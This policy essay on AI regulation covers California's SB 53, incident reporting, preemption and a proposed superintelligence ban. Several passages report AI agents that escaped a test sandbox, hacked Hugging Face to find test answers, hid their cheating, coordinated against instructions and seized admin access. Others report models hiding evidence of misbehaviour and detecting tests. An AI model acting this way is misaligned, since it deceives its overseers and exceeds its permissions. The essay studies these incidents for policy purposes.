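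Companies can exert this influence on a weak government too. CAISI needs a company's permission to test its models, so a company could respond to a harsh report by refusing access to its next model. A legal right of access would remove that threat. Independent technical staff would also help officials judge what companies tell them about each other. The June directive followed a warning from a US company. That warning may have been justified, but a government that cannot test such a claim could shut down one company's model because a competitor exaggerated the danger.

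Stronger powers could also be abused. An administration that could stop any model might threaten a company that criticised it or refused a military contract. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the directive had made developers and customers worry about the government's willingness to intervene. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

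The federal government has been moving towards more secrecy and more control by the president's staff. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* says The Information reported a plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money. But Trump has also put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and neglects consumers' privacy and civil rights.

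The June directive is good evidence that the danger is real, but it is a weak reason to reject a shutdown law, because the government found a way to stop an AI model even though Congress had never given it a specific power to do so. California's proposal would at least define what officials must prove and direct them to use the mildest measure that works. A company could still lose several days of business before a judge heard its case. The state would need to keep that period short, especially if hospitals or other essential services relied on the model.

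### Whether expertise or duties should come first

New reporting duties will mostly produce paperwork if officials cannot understand the reports, which is a reason to hire experts first. But CAISI's history suggests that expertise without legal duties is fragile. Three years after its creation, the center has a small budget, no guaranteed access to models and no law that protects its existence. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told the Associated Press that the center's mission is unclear when the largest companies are also setting up their own testing and hiring outside evaluators.

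Congress could make the center's position more secure. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to go further and make the June order's protections mandatory, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). If reviews were mandatory, a new administration could not easily eliminate the need for testers.

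The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, which gave officials time to work with developers before considering fines. New York will make large developers help pay for the office that supervises them, which ties its funding to the duties it enforces. Both approaches seem more promising than waiting to impose duties until an agency is fully staffed, because legislators have little reason to fund experts who have nothing to enforce.

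A mistake about whether to stop a model does much more damage than an unread report. A mistaken shutdown could cut off thousands of customers, while a failure to act could allow a disaster. If California creates the power to stop models before it has skilled staff or reliable auditors, officials will have to decide whether to use it based on what the developer or one of its competitors tells them.

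## The case for fewer rules and the case for a ban

California's November recommendations would add standards, tests and shutdown orders to a law built on disclosure. Some critics think the law already regulates the wrong thing, because the danger of AI depends on how people use it. Others think no set of reports, tests or lawsuits would make it safe to build a machine that people cannot control.

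### Regulating uses instead of models

Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, and Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, argue that AI rules should depend mainly on what people use a model for and whether its training data suits that purpose. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (2025), they compare experienced drivers taking heavy Ford pickup trucks down a narrow street at 10 miles per hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous despite their size, and the same traffic laws apply to both groups.

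Suppose a developer trains a model mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, and rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa then use it to analyse patients' records. The records differ from the training data, so the model may make mistakes that later fine-tuning can only partly correct. The model could fall far below any compute threshold, and regulators could not detect the problem from its compute total.

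Frazier and Reddie suggest a rating system like the one the video game industry runs for itself. Developers would disclose which subjects their training data covers, where it came from, how old it is and how the model performs on tests for bias. Specialists would rate the model for particular uses, and auditors would check those ratings against its performance in practice. Companies could run the system voluntarily, or CAISI could run it if they didn't.

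This approach suits biased or unreliable software, which the American frontier laws leave out, but it works less well for the dangers those laws address. A general-purpose model can help one user with homework and another with a pathogen, so its developer cannot list its uses in advance. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute may be a rough guide to capability for models that design synthetic organisms or do scientific research on their own. They would also let a compute threshold trigger closer scrutiny of training data and intended uses, which is similar to Heim and Koessler's idea of an initial filter.

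A model can also do harm before it has any customers. Frazier and Reddie wrote that a small system in a sensitive setting might do more damage than a large one "confined to a research lab". But a rule about how customers use AI would not have applied to the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, instead proposes enforcing existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft when an AI system breaks them, with narrow amendments where those laws fall short. Enforcement is simple when a criminal directs the system but harder when an AI agent commits fraud without instructions, a gap that Rhode Island's liability bill tries to close.

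### One light national standard

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on the development and use of AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under that plan, states could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when other people used their models unlawfully, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. States also could not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator, according to A&O Shearman's *White House publishes national AI legislative framework*.

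Businesses have a reasonable complaint about conflicting state laws. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they need to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his warning that such rules cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of a state. A company with 20 employees may need much the same legal advice as one with 20,000, but has far less revenue to pay for it.

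CCIA has also put a number on the benefits. In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Cheaper contracts account for $39 billion. The government will spend about $1.3 trillion over the decade on consultants, accountants, lawyers and similar contractors. Wagener assumed that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and that competition would force contractors to pass on the savings:

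$1.3 trillion × 15% × 20% = $39 billion

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. Wagener then added up each year's gains and multiplied the total by 17.3%, the share of output the federal government usually collects.

This figure counts the entire economic benefit of AI as a benefit of preemption. It is right only if AI would add nothing to output for a decade while state laws remained in force, but Wagener wrote only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". Suppose preemption raised adoption across the economy by 20%, the figure Wagener used for contractors, and output gains rose in proportion. Preemption would then account for a sixth of the Penn Wharton gain, with extra tax revenue of about $94 billion and a total benefit of about $133 billion.

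Wagener's figures changed a great deal between May and November 2025. In May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. Its estimate of contract savings was higher than the November version's, at $65 billion, because it assumed a 25% productivity gain. But it added the same $120 billion to output every year, while the November version assumed the gains would build up.

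The November estimate also has little bearing on frontier AI laws. It counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using a list from July of that year, before California, New York or Illinois had enacted its frontier law. Those three laws now share most of their definitions, so preempting them would save developers much less than one would expect from a count of 131.

A national standard could also be strict. At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states deal with fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

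Congress has not passed any such standard, so preemption could remove existing rules without replacing them. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, makes this objection to Frazier and Adam Thierer, another critic of state laws. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

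### Would early liability rules hurt small developers?

Frazier had supported that moratorium partly because of liability. According to Weil's reply, Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Frazier also thought it was too early for courts to act because people had not yet agreed on what responsible AI development looks like, and that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply the rules consistently. A start-up that sells its model nationwide might have to follow court decisions in 50 states before it knew which precautions were enough.

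Weil answered that the basic elements of negligence are already much the same across the country, and that strict liability would spare a developer from following a different list of precautions in each state. But he accepted that there was a case for federal liability rules. He also thought that officials' lack of expertise was a reason to favour liability, which leaves the choice of safeguards to developers.

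Weil's reply deals with the cost of compliance better than the cost of losing a case. A verdict that OpenAI could easily pay might bankrupt a start-up. State courts could also still disagree about whether a developer is responsible for a criminal's misuse of its model. Lawmakers could spare most small companies by applying strict liability only to very large models, as the Future of Life Institute's model legislation does. People injured by smaller models would still have to prove negligence.

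### Why some people want to stop development

A report about a dangerous model helps only if someone can still stop the model, and damages help only if there are survivors to compensate and a company able to pay. These conditions may not hold if a model escapes its developer's control and spreads copies of itself. Even good reports might give little warning, since models can often detect when they are being tested. Supporters of a ban therefore want the government to step in before anyone builds such a model.

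AI that helps build its successors could leave officials even less time. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. At that rate, models would improve about as much in the three months between a developer's internal-risk summaries to California as they previously did in six.

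Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, cite the escapes of 2026 as evidence that developers are losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) also lists three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company.

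Sanders's office said in early September that AI companies had promised to pause if their technology became too hard to control, but had taken no meaningful steps to do so. OpenAI's pause came later that month, but no law required it.

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence set safety rules. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor models throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and courts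 could dissolve companies that broke it.

Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March, to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. That would limit the growth of computing power, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres. A draft of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a statement backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely, and strong public support. The Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence would instead be permanent.

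### A ban that reaches today's models

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That might have covered a model no better than an ordinary office worker. By the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors were describing AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity, and neither specified whether the comparison was with an average person or the best experts.

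A separate part of the bill goes further and bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, even inside a company. Criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

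In a press release reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw existing systems. A business that had downloaded an open model with either ability could be breaking the law by keeping it.

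This was at least partly intentional, since Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. The objection therefore shows that a ban on "superintelligence" would affect far more than some future machine, though not that the policy is wrong. The wording is also a problem in a criminal law, because an engineer can measure whether a model speeds up research but cannot easily know how much is "greatly", or which other traits "could lead to" superintelligence.

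Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna, a cosponsor of the original bill, plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His bill would also make it a crime for AI company employees to deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. These proposals have a clearer target, but they would still need a definition to distinguish a model that designs its successor from one that helps engineers write code.

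### If other countries carry on

The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American ban would not depend on China's consent. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said China was unlikely to follow if the United States stopped. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, found parts of the bill defensible but called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI "too broad". RedState's *Sanders’ Gift to Beijing* (2026) reports both comments.

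Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear arms control with the Soviet Union. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* also cites statements by AI executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that they would slow down if others did. However, checking compliance could be harder than counting missiles, because inspectors would need to know how a company used the chips in its own data centres.

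### What each side has to be right about

The case for fewer rules depends on serious harm coming mostly from people misusing AI, and on police and courts being able to deal with it afterwards. The escapes during testing are evidence against the first point. The case also depends on state laws slowing AI adoption substantially, which CCIA's estimate assumes rather than demonstrates. Some supporters promise a national standard to replace state laws, but Congress would have to pass it.

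The case for a ban holds only if companies could soon build a model that escapes human control for good, and reliable safeguards will not arrive first. The incidents of 2026, in which models escaped and concealed what they were doing, give it some support, but none came close to a catastrophe. Officials would also have to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished, and other governments would have to cooperate or fall behind. If the danger is smaller than supporters think, a ban would delay useful medicines and could give China the lead, but if they are right, waiting for proof could be fatal.

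Neither side would rely only on developers' own reports. Frazier and Reddie want auditors to catch companies that provide inaccurate information, and even the Trump administration's voluntary accord calls for external audits. Sanders and Casar want a federal department to inspect models throughout development. They disagree most about what should happen when a model fails. Frazier and Reddie would give it a worse rating, while Sanders and Casar would have the government remove its dangerous capabilities or supervise its destruction.

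## Do reporting duties reveal what governments need to know?

Supporters of SB 53 expected it to give officials warning of dangerous models before a disaster. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the answers. An early-warning system should catch an event like this, because the break-in showed what the models could do while the damage was still small.

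### Who disclosed the attack, and when

OpenAI gave the fullest timeline on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission.
- On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The people leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating.
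- From 9 July, agents searched outside services for answers, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the break-in.
- On 19 July, an automated alert led OpenAI to investigate. By the next day its staff had connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore disclosed the attack first. It had stopped the intrusion itself but did not know which model had caused it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then went public within two days of its own alert, much faster than the 15 days SB 53 allows for a report to the state.

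The events of late May matter more for early warning. OpenAI dates the agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May. If that access had triggered a 15-day reporting deadline, California would have received a report by 10 June, four weeks before the attack. The report would have helped only if someone in the state's emergency office had recognised the danger, which OpenAI's own incident leaders missed in July.

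SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but this is less certain than press accounts suggest. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) gives the same threshold. Both accounts omit the law's deception clause, which applies even if nobody is hurt. That clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exemption may not cover it.

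A state lawyer could argue that OpenAI owed a report because the agents had communicated through channels it had not approved and, according to Axios, tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a barrier is not deception, or that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of mass deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company is the first to judge whether it must report, so officials may never hear of the cases it decides not to report. The same doubt about what must be reported would arise in New York and Illinois, despite their shorter deadlines.

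The exemption for tests makes sense as long as the model stays inside the test. Developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a duty to report it every time would discourage them from looking for it. That reason no longer applies once a model reaches another company's computers. Two House members cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the bill's reporting duty would also exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack.

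Officials may have known more than the public did. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Any report to California would be confidential, so until the state publishes its first anonymised summary in 2027, outsiders cannot judge how much it has learned.

Even a prompt disclosure can leave out a lot. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its test environment "highly isolated". Five weeks later it disclosed that agents had been getting online since May. The company was still investigating in July, so the gap does not prove it hid anything. But an official who had only the first statement would have treated a recurring problem as a single failure. This is a good reason to require follow-up reports as well as fast initial ones.

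### 27 incidents or more than 80

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the larger figure also exceeds the number outside researchers had found. No court has tested these allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks.

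OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It did not dispute either count in the parts of the reply that news outlets quoted.

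Both counts could have been made in good faith, because companies have no agreed definition of a loss of control. Suppose one agent breaks into a hospital's database and another visits a public website during a test that was supposed to be offline. An engineer might log both, while a communications team might think only the first was worth announcing. In July, OpenAI distinguished the accounts its agents had taken over from the public web tools they had only used.

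That explanation became less convincing after 16 September, when, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later the gap was still more than 50 incidents. OpenAI may still have been reviewing some of them, but in that case it should have been able to say so.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, had counted 44 incidents across the major developers by late July. METR included agents that had faked their results or acted against their users' intentions, so its total does not measure the same thing as California's. Still, METR's total for several companies was smaller than the number OpenAI reportedly gave investigators for itself alone.

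California would not learn much from a total anyway, because officials also need to know which models were involved, what they reached and how long they ran before someone stopped them. According to the state's complaint, an agent escaped during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until people intervened. If that is true, the company had improved its detection more than its ability to stop a model.

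California says it could not get such details for most of the incidents. According to its complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Other officials have also asked for basic facts. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask about a staff member's remark, reported by Time, that compared the public warning with related incidents inside the company. A coalition of 15 states has made a similar demand, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

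OpenAI has a fair point about being singled out. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. Meta has since disclosed one. A developer that says nothing may have good security, poor monitoring or a policy of silence, and outsiders cannot tell which. As long as disclosure is voluntary and each company defines incidents for itself, the company that reports 27 incidents looks worse than one that reports none. A shared legal definition of an incident would reduce this disadvantage for companies that disclose.

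### Anthropic's research speed and the missing evidence

Some of the most important facts about frontier AI, such as how much AI is speeding up its own development, are not incidents. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

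METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It read both a public and a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

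Those two uses of "twice" do not directly contradict each other. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what its staff could have done without AI. Two months later, METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. Three of the models METR considered finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the August report could not have covered all of them. The gap between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic understated the acceleration than METR's comparison of the public report with the private evidence.

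The unreleased models also explain a smaller discrepancy. Anthropic published an acceleration figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure on the same kind of benchmark index was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a year, Anthropic would make about 20 months of progress at its old pace by the first figure and about 23 by the second. The difference is well within METR's margin of error, but it illustrates how transparency reports that are due only when a company releases a model can leave out its most capable models, which may still be internal.

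The confidential summaries of internal risks that SB 53 requires would not solve this problem, because the state cannot demand the data behind them. If Anthropic sent California the same conclusion it published in August, an official could not find the understatement that METR found.

The public cannot check METR's conclusion either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could still disclose how much access it had and whether each finding relied on redacted material. METR's access was unusually good, because Anthropic had allowed roughly 15 staff interviews and shared data on unreleased models, but METR acknowledged that its report did not make the evidence transparent.

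Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about other developers is serious, because a rival that copied Anthropic's methods would add to the danger METR was measuring. But it does not justify withholding the details from government officials who have a duty of confidentiality.

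Companies do not always redact this much. METR also assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Developers seem more willing to let outsiders publish evidence about how their models misbehave than about what makes their research fast. A law that allows trade-secret redactions will therefore be less useful for measuring the pace of AI progress than for learning about accidents.

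Before the August report, Anthropic's February report had also relied substantially on material the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, as METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers had to trust either the company's interpretation of those tests or METR's opinion of that interpretation.

### Larger studies of disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic may not be typical. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores a broader group of developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and some of the companies, so part of the fall comes from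 stricter scoring. The index predates SB 53's entry into force, so it cannot show whether the law has helped, but it supports the California legislature's view that voluntary reporting was uneven.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

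However, Wang and colleagues could score only what the companies had made public. A zero might mean that a company left its weights unprotected, or that it protected them well but did not disclose how. Outsiders who study compliance with SB 53's safety frameworks will have the same difficulty. A framework may promise limits on internal use of a powerful model, but only someone with access to the company can tell whether staff followed them.

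Publication helps outsiders notice when companies weaken their promises. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found in its AI Safety Index of nine companies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if models became too dangerous. The institute could identify these changes because the companies had put their earlier promises in writing.

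However, SB 53 may already be leading companies to make weaker promises. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. He says the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism and the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who listed safety measures that had hurt the company, including its support for SB 53. If Calvin is right, readers would learn less from the framework, which Anthropic could be fined for breaking, than from its voluntary policy.

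One of the best results for disclosure laws comes from drinking water. Since the late 1990s, US water utilities have had to report contaminants and violations to their customers each year, and larger utilities have had to mail the report to every customer. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared 517 Massachusetts water systems between 1990 and 2003. It found that the mailing requirement reduced total violations at the larger utilities by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%.

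Those utilities already had to meet legal limits on contaminants, which they measured with standard tests, so a customer could see at once whether the water had exceeded the limit for lead. A Californian who reads a frontier developer's risk summary has no legal limit to compare it with, and the developer usually chose the test. The water study is therefore good evidence that publicity can improve the behaviour of organisations that already have clear standards, but much weaker evidence that disclosure can work before anyone has set such standards.

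Research on factory pollution shows that companies' own measurements can be unreliable. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, factories must report their toxic emissions. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared those reports with readings from government air monitors. Factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar falls in the air nearby. California has no comparable monitors for frontier AI, and METR's work at Anthropic is one of the few cases in which an outsider has been able to make such a comparison.

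### Better definitions would fix only part of the problem

SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident is the simplest explanation for why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack. If the law had covered escapes that injured nobody, OpenAI would have had to report the attack, and perhaps the internet access in May as well. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they treat sorting the reports as a separate problem. If five companies each reported 80 incidents, the state would have 400 reports to read. Most might be trivial, and the May warning could easily have looked trivial too.

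Higher fines would have made little difference to these cases, because a company cannot be fined for failing to report what the law does not require it to report. Fines would matter more if the definition were wider, because a developer would then have to weigh the embarrassment of disclosure against the fine for staying silent.

A wider definition also would not help when the developer does not know what happened. The usual argument for disclosure assumes that the company has facts the government lacks, but in July, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did, and one OpenAI team had seen warning signs that the leaders of a later response did not understand. In October, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour (METR, *Updates*). If an agent deletes the records of what it did, its developer may file an honest report that leaves out the most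 important event. Reporting duties therefore need to come with standards for monitoring and record-keeping.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that people know about these failures only because companies disclosed them. OpenAI published a timeline that included its own missed warnings. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report revealed that one of its safeguards had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind because the company had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. Governor Newsom's recommendations for wider incident reporting drew on the year's published incidents, so the information has already influenced policy.

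This reply defends openness well, but SB 53 less well. Hugging Face announced the attack because it was the victim. OpenAI explained its part only after that announcement, and California learned of the higher incident count through an investigation. Anthropic invited METR to see its data and chose to reveal the gap in its safeguard. None of these public discoveries came from a report that SB 53 is known to have required, though the state's confidential files may contain warnings that prompted action out of public view.

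They also depended on events a government cannot count on. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and kept good enough records to reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions. A less capable victim might have missed it. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR (2026) said their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or how the company had investigated. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

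Between 13 and 19 July, after breaking into Hugging Face, the agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. This second breach had no outside victim who could have announced it, and the public knows about it because OpenAI chose to publish it. Under SB 53's current definition, another developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to tell anyone about such a breach.

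## Does training compute still identify the models that matter?

Even a wider definition of a safety incident would apply only to models above the compute threshold, and many important models may be below it. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations each. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used far less compute than that, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*.

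Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations, but it must publish transparency reports only for models that themselves exceed that threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have exceeded it. If they did, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, but SB 53 did not require transparency reports for most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

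McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. The claim is hard to confirm, because the models belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. Whatever the models' size, SB 53's narrow definition of an incident would have been an obstacle to applying the rules to the attack.

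Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It expects this to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for recommending a rule against its own interest, though claiming to be more efficient also helps promote the company.

### How developers get more ability from less training

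Better training algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a level of hacking skill that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. The compute needed would fall from three times the American threshold to a third of it within two years, but the skill would be just as dangerous.

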